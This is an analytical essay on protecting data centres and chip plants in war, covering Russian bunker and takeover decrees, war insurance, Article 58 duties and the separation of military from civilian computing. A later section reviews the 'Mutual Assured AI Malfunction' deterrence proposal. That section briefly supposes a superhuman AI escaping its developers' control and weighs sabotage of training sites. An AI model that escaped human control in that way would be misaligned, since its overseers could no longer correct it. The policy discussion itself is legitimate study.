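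Russia's digital ministry has approved recommendations for protecting critical data centres, according to The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026), which cites the newspaper Kommersant. The recommendations sort these sites into three classes. The top class covers sites whose damage would disrupt government functions for at least an hour. The middle class covers sites that support important systems in a region or an industry, and the lowest covers corporate sites whose loss would mainly hurt their owner. The recommendations call for new strategic sites to be built underground or in bunkers, with cooling and power protected as well as the server halls. They also call for existing strategic sites to be made harder to see from the air and given several layers of defence.

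Operators have already begun putting up anti-drone netting, and The Insider reports that such measures could raise providers' prices by as much as 10 per cent. For an existing data centre, protecting the outdoor equipment is probably the best use of the money. A small drone that hits a transformer or a cooling unit can shut down the whole site, although the servers survive and may run again once the damaged equipment is replaced. Nets will not stop a cruise missile. According to a document leaked from the Russian oil company Rosneft, many of these defences could not guarantee a site's safety from explosions or debris. Smoke screens do little against a drone that steers by satellite to a building's fixed coordinates.

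Hardening suits chip factories less well. A reinforced roof might keep out a small drone, but the shock, dust and smoke from a nearby hit can still ruin the machines inside. It is better to stop the missile before it arrives, but air defence takes many people and weapons and a lot of money. In the Second World War, Germany kept hundreds of thousands of people and thousands of heavy guns at home to protect its cities and factories, when its armies badly needed them at the front. Today an interceptor for the American Patriot system costs several million dollars, while a Shahed-type drone costs some tens of thousands. Guns and interceptor drones reduce this difference in cost, but they can do little against ballistic missiles.

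A country can provide that kind of cover for a handful of fabs, and Taiwan's fabs stand near cities and bases that the armed forces would defend anyway. But it cannot put an air-defence battery beside every data centre when there are as many as in Russia, which had 181 in February 2026.

### Stocks and staff

Stocks of ball bearings helped Germany through the raids on Schweinfurt. Stockpiling would also work for some chips. The simple, rugged circuits in missiles change slowly and take up little space, so a defence ministry could buy several years' supply at modest cost. AI processors are expensive, and newer ones soon do far more work for the same electricity, so a reserve of them would lose much of its value in storage. Keeping the extra processors running in several places would be cheaper, because they would do useful work in peacetime.

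Fabs can stockpile the materials they use. Before Russia invaded in 2022, Ukrainian companies purified around half of the neon that chipmakers use in their lasers, and the industry got through the loss by using its stocks and finding other suppliers. Data-centre operators cannot store computing, but they can keep spares of the equipment that takes longest to replace. Large transformers may take two years or more to arrive, so one spare could help recovery more than a thousand spare servers.

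The British precedent for protecting staff is the Civil Defence Act of 1939, which required employers with more than 50 people in vulnerable areas to provide shelters. Sirens could stop a whole factory for aircraft that were going somewhere else, so many managers posted spotters on the roof, and the workers stayed at their machines until the spotter saw bombers close by.

Chip factories must also choose between sheltering workers and keeping production going, since every evacuation interrupts it. When a strong earthquake struck Taiwan on 3 April 2024, TSMC evacuated some of its fabs and said that more than 70 per cent of its machines were running again within ten hours. A fab can tolerate one such interruption, but not three a night. A fab in range of missiles therefore needs shelters a minute or two from the clean room, automatic shut-off for toxic gases, and probably a modern version of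 the roof spotters who warned wartime factories when bombers were close. A data centre is easier to evacuate because it has only a few technicians.

### Russia takes control

The British government sometimes took war production out of the hands of the companies running it. In May 1940 the new minister for aircraft production took the Castle Bromwich Spitfire plant away from the car maker Lord Nuffield, whose managers had yet to deliver an aircraft, and gave it to Vickers. In 1943 the government took over the whole of the aircraft company Short Brothers.

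Russia has adopted similar powers over data centres. Antoniuk (2026), in *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats*, reports that President Putin signed a decree in late August, about six weeks before the first strike on Yandex. It lets the government take temporary control of critical infrastructure if operators fail to protect it adequately, including from drones. The decree covers energy, telecommunications, transport and utilities. According to Russian media, it also affects data centres, especially those hosting systems for government agencies, banks and major service providers.

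The threat gives owners a strong reason to spend on defences. Under the shadow scheme, the British state paid for the buildings it wanted, whereas Russian operators have to pay for nets and barriers themselves. Nikita Tsaplin, who runs the hosting company RUVDS, expected a significant rise in capital spending, which would eventually be passed on to customers.

The November decree went further, ordering private data-centre owners to reserve 10 per cent of their space and capacity for the state's needs and giving them ten days to comply. Meduza's *Putin clears the way for state takeovers of noncompliant data centers* (2026) reports that on 7 December Putin signed another decree, which allows the state to take temporary control of data centres that fail to reserve this share. The digital development minister had told operators that the reserve would support "whitelists", the websites and services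 that stay reachable when the authorities cut off mobile internet.

Most operators probably do not have a tenth of their capacity idle. *Putin issues data center order after Ukrainian drone attacks* (Cole, 2026) says that, under the plan Russian newspapers reported in November, operators without that much spare would have to disconnect lower-priority customers. Operators that leased the reserve to someone else would have to be able to hand it over within 24 hours. The plan covers only commercial centres that rent out space, not those that companies such as banks run for themselves. Five companies control two-thirds of Russia's roughly 200 data centres, so the government has few owners to deal with.

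In effect this is rationing, with civilian customers served last, as German farmers were for nitrogen. It also affects the legal position of the buildings, but a general reserve in every commercial centre does not make each of them a target, just as Britain's general power to requisition merchant ships during the Falklands War did not make every merchant ship one. Work for the state is not necessarily military, and a website for paying taxes is a civilian object. Ukraine would need evidence that the army was going to use the reserve in a particular building. But if the commission that controls the reserve starts giving it to military users, such evidence will become easier to find, and every customer in those buildings will be in more danger.

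### Who pays for the damage

Before the Second World War, British insurers agreed not to cover war damage to property on land, because one bad month could have bankrupted them all. From 1939 the state instead ran a compulsory insurance scheme for traders' stocks. The War Damage Act of 1941 then made owners of buildings contribute to a common fund, with a separate scheme for plant and machinery.

Data-centre owners have nothing like that. Abuwasel notes that ordinary property and business-interruption policies frequently exclude war, and that the special policies that cover it are complex and often lead to disputes with the insurer. Suing the attacker is unlikely to help either. In 1898, during the Spanish-American War, the US Navy cut telegraph cables that belonged to a British company, and in 1923 an arbitration tribunal refused the company compensation. The company's concession from Spain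 had required it to carry official Spanish messages. Abuwasel thinks cloud companies that host government work would fare no better.

The contract therefore determines who bears the loss. Most contracts contain a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when events beyond its control prevent it from performing. Hickey and colleagues advise companies to name war, sanctions and government action expressly in these clauses, because a general clause often covers only unforeseeable events. A cloud company would now struggle to argue that a drone strike on a data centre in Dubai was unforeseeable, as it could have done in February 2026.

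Dubai's courts may be stricter still. In 2017 they held that a charter operator had promised a result and had to bear the loss from a flight cancelled when Saudi Arabia closed its airspace during the war in Yemen. Abuwasel expects the courts to treat a disabled cloud site the same way, so the provider would have to refund its customers. He may be too confident, because the charter company signed its contract during the war, whereas many of Amazon's customers in the Emirates signed before there was any fighting to foresee.

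In Russia, Wildberries and Yandex have already rewritten their terms, and the cost falls on small traders and customers, who are least able to insure themselves.

Some American government contracts, by contrast, require essential services to continue through a crisis. A provider that has lost half its servers might therefore be free to stop serving a bank but not the Pentagon. Hickey and colleagues also suggest that companies ask public-sector customers to cover losses caused by the customer's own use of the service. In the United States, companies can usually get this protection only in narrow circumstances, such as when an agency has designated a risk as "unusually hazardous". A company that takes on military work and then loses its building to a missile could argue that the customer should share the cost. Foreign investors could also bring claims under investment treaties, many of which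 oblige the host state to take reasonable care to protect their property, though national security exceptions may defeat a claim during a war.

A state scheme on the British model would share the cost more fairly. It could also give governments some leverage, for example through higher premiums for buildings that mix military and civilian work.

### The defender's legal duties

Article 58 of Additional Protocol I sets out what a state must do to protect its own civilians from the enemy's attacks. The ICRC's online casebook lists three duties, all of which apply "to the maximum extent feasible":

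- The state must endeavour to move civilians and civilian objects under its control away from military objectives.
- It must avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas.
- It must take other necessary precautions to protect civilians, such as building shelters and training civil defence services.

The casebook describes these duties as weaker than the attacker's, because they are worded only as duties to "endeavour" and "avoid". Even so, the Yugoslavia tribunal said in 2000 that Article 58 is part of customary law, so it also binds Iran, Israel and the United States. If a defender breaks these duties, the attacker is still bound by its own. If an army hides its software among hospital records, for example, the enemy must still weigh the harm to patients.

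According to the ICRC's commentary, the duty on siting should begin before any war. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) likewise argue in *Data Centers at War* that peacetime decisions on where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the risks civilians face when fighting starts. The rule is awkward for cloud operators, who like to build near cities, where the customers and network links are, and have to keep the zones of one region fairly close together. Densely populated countries worried about the rule from the start, and South Korea said during the drafting that the rule did not restrict a state's military installations on its own territory.

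Separating military from civilian work is much easier now than it was in 1940. Germany could not move Essen away from the Krupp works, and the workers had to live nearby. A government today can leave the buildings and the people where they are and move the military work to another site.

Because South Korea keeps its defence data centre separate, a North Korean attack on it in 2017 did not affect civilian services, according to Just Security. A state that needs a commercial provider can still ask for physically separate sites, such as the self-contained modular data centres that Amazon supplies to the Defense Department, which can work in places with little infrastructure.

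How much of this is compulsory depends on what "feasible" means, which lawyers have not settled. UNIDIR leaves open whether the law requires strict physical separation, and who should take which steps when one state hosts a data centre, another uses it and a company runs it. Hickey and colleagues doubt that many firms can separate military from civilian work at present, since a government customer often buys the same service as everyone else. They suggest labelling military workloads so that the company at least knows where they are, though this helps civilians only if somebody then moves those workloads.

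Jensen (2017), in *Precautions against the effects of attacks in urban areas*, argues for a stricter standard of what is feasible, since modern technology makes it easier for defenders to separate military and civilian objects, and would hold commanders criminally responsible for neglecting to do so. Cloud computing supports the first half of that argument. A ministry that can spend billions on commercial computing can ask for separate buildings, and will struggle to explain why they weren't feasible. Israel's case for using commercial clouds shows only that it needs the providers' equipment, which they could install somewhere else. A small country under sudden attack has a better excuse for not separating them. Criminal punishment seems further off, because the statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a crime to use civilians as shields but not to put a data centre in the wrong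 place.

### The protection dilemma

Several writers want governments to treat data centres as more than commercial buildings. Rough (2025), in *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield*, calls them strategic assets and asks for doctrine, policy and investment that reflect this. Amoah and colleagues want them classed as critical infrastructure, with protection beyond cybersecurity. Inverarity (2026), in *The world's internet infrastructure is under threat*, calls for an international legal framework for data centres and seabed cables, which would be a kind of special protection.

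An enemy can use a government's label for a building as evidence, though the label does not change the building's status in the law of armed conflict. If a government announces that hospitals and banks depend on a data centre, an attacker can no longer claim that harm to patients was unforeseeable. Announcing that the armed forces depend on it gives the attacker part of its legal case. Governments would do well to describe these sites as essential civilian services, provided that is true. Hickey and colleagues similarly advise companies to publicise the civilian nature of their sites and the harm that an attack would cause.

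Military defences raise a similar problem. Soldiers and anti-aircraft guns are lawful targets almost wherever they are, so a battery on the roof of a data centre gives the enemy a lawful target there. The servers below remain civilian if they do only civilian work, but a missile aimed at the guns may still burn them. The Protocol allows dams and nuclear power stations to have weapons purely for their defence without losing their special protection, but it has no such rule for data centres. An army can reduce the danger by placing its launchers some way off, since most air-defence missiles have a range of many kilometres. Police or private guards against saboteurs don't create this problem.

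Pooling computing for military use carries the greatest risk. Buzatu warned in March that putting military data and models into shared commercial clouds makes civilian infrastructure a more plausible target and civilian harm harder to contain. A national computing reserve that gave the armed forces priority would deliberately and publicly put military and civilian work on the same systems.

Separation avoids that, but it shows the enemy exactly where to aim. Take again the country with six equal, fully used data centres, whose army needs 5 per cent of their total capacity. Suppose the army can either spread its work across all six or build military-only sites, each big enough to do all its computing. If every strike succeeds, the results are these:

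| Arrangement | Strikes needed to stop the army's computing | Civilian computing lost | New capacity to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work spread across six shared centres | 6 | 100% | None |
| Two military-only sites | 2 | None | 10% of the original total |
| Four military-only sites | 4 | None | 20% of the original total |

The shared arrangement in the first row looks best from a purely military point of view, because it is free and takes six strikes to defeat. But the army's safety there comes from the civilians around it, and a weak state facing a strong enemy will be most tempted to rely on them. Renting from a commercial cloud because it is cheap and good is lawful, unlike deliberately using civilians as a shield, but the effect on the other customers may be the same.

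The army can make its own data centres safer without burdening civilians. It can put them in bunkers and keep their locations secret. It could also have twenty modular centres in containers that move around. But it should not plan to fall back on commercial data centres if it loses its own, because an enemy that learned of a definite plan to use particular buildings could argue that their purpose was now military.

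This solution doesn't work for large AI training runs. A training cluster has to stay together on one site, so it is hard to hide and too big for a few containers. An army that wants to train its own large models in wartime has to accept a big, visible target and put it far from anyone's home.

The same is true of chip production. In 2024 the US government awarded Intel up to $3 billion under the Secure Enclave programme to make advanced chips for the armed forces. An enemy that could show which Intel plant did this work would have a much better case for attacking it than for attacking a TSMC plant whose customers make phones. A separate, smaller factory for military chips would put fewer civilian workers and customers at risk, but a leading-edge one would cost many billions of dollars and sit idle most of the time. A dedicated plant is practical for the older chips that most weapons use.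 Russia had one in Bryansk, but left it too close to the Ukrainian border.

### Leaving data centres open to sabotage

All of these measures assume that protection is desirable, but a 2025 paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, makes a proposal that depends on some data centres staying vulnerable. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They fear that one country might build AI far more capable than people and use it to dominate the others, or lose control of it. A rival that saw this coming would first spy on the project, then use covert cyberattacks to spoil the training run, then attack the power supply or cooling, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. If every major power knows that the others can do this, none has much to gain from racing ahead.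 They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union chose to stay exposed to each other's ballistic missiles, agreeing in a treaty to build almost no defences against them. They did so because a country that felt safe behind such defences might be readier to strike first. By the same logic, a government that buries its largest AI data centre in a mountain may alarm its rivals into attacking before the work is finished.

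The scheme is also less hostile to civilians than it sounds. It proposes building these data centres far from cities, which is close to the precaution in Article 58, and having states tell each other in advance how they would escalate. The scheme covers only the few sites that train the most advanced models, so a government could protect the data centre that runs its banks without weakening the deterrent.

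Critics have doubted that the scheme would work. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argued that rivals cannot easily see how far an AI project has progressed, or be sure that sabotage would set it back for long. Three analysts at the RAND Corporation, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, questioned the nuclear comparison and feared that the scheme would encourage preventive attacks. The scheme threatens a first strike based on an intelligence estimate, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks has replied that rivals need not see everything, because uncertainty about being sabotaged can deter.

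The attacks of 2026 support both sides of this argument. They make the threat more believable, since a few drones shut down large data centres that had almost no defence. But within about three weeks of the October strikes, Russia responded by recommending bunkers, and a government that expects attacks is unlikely to leave its most valuable computers in the open for the sake of stability. The 1972 treaty worked for as long as it did because both sides signed it and satellites could check it. No one has proposed terms for data centres that a government under fire would accept.

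The proposal also faces a legal obstacle. Training a powerful model is not an armed attack, so the proposal relies on states threatening something the UN Charter normally forbids. The law is less clear on quiet cyber sabotage, which may be why that option is near the bottom of the ladder.

### Disabling Taiwan's chip plants

A defender can also make its factories useless to an invader. The British officer John Norton-Griffiths wrecked Romania's oil wells and refineries in late 1916, as the German army approached. The Germans restored production to about a third of its pre-war level in 1917 and about 80 per cent in 1918, so the destruction delayed their use of the oil but did not prevent it.

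Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed something similar for Taiwan in 2021, in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*. They suggested that Taiwan and the United States threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded, perhaps with an automatic mechanism. Because China also depends on those chips, conquest would then do it serious harm. They did not expect the threat alone to deter an invasion, and saw it as one part of a strategy that would also reassure Beijing.

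The proposal to destroy Taiwan's chip plants if China invades has an advantage over relying on American troops, since it could work without anyone fighting China. An invader would also find a wrecked fab far harder to repair than an oil well, because the machines and materials come from countries that would probably stop selling them. But if a captured plant could not run without foreign suppliers, as Taiwan's National Security Bureau believes, there is no need to destroy it. China's leaders also want Taiwan for reasons that have little to do with chips, and may accept the loss. The Taiwanese would suffer most, because they would lose their largest industry whether or not the invasion succeeded. In 2023, after an American congressman had floated the idea, Taiwan's defence minister said his forces would not tolerate anyone bombing the plants.

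Switching the machines off is a better version of the same idea. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML had told Dutch officials it could disable its machines in Taiwan remotely. No one would die, and if Taiwan drove the invaders out, the company could presumably turn the machines back on. Taiwan and its suppliers would be stopping their own equipment, which is not an attack in the legal sense, so the rules on military objectives would not apply. But the shutdown command would create a new weakness, because an enemy who hacked it could stop every leading-edge machine on the island without firing a missile.
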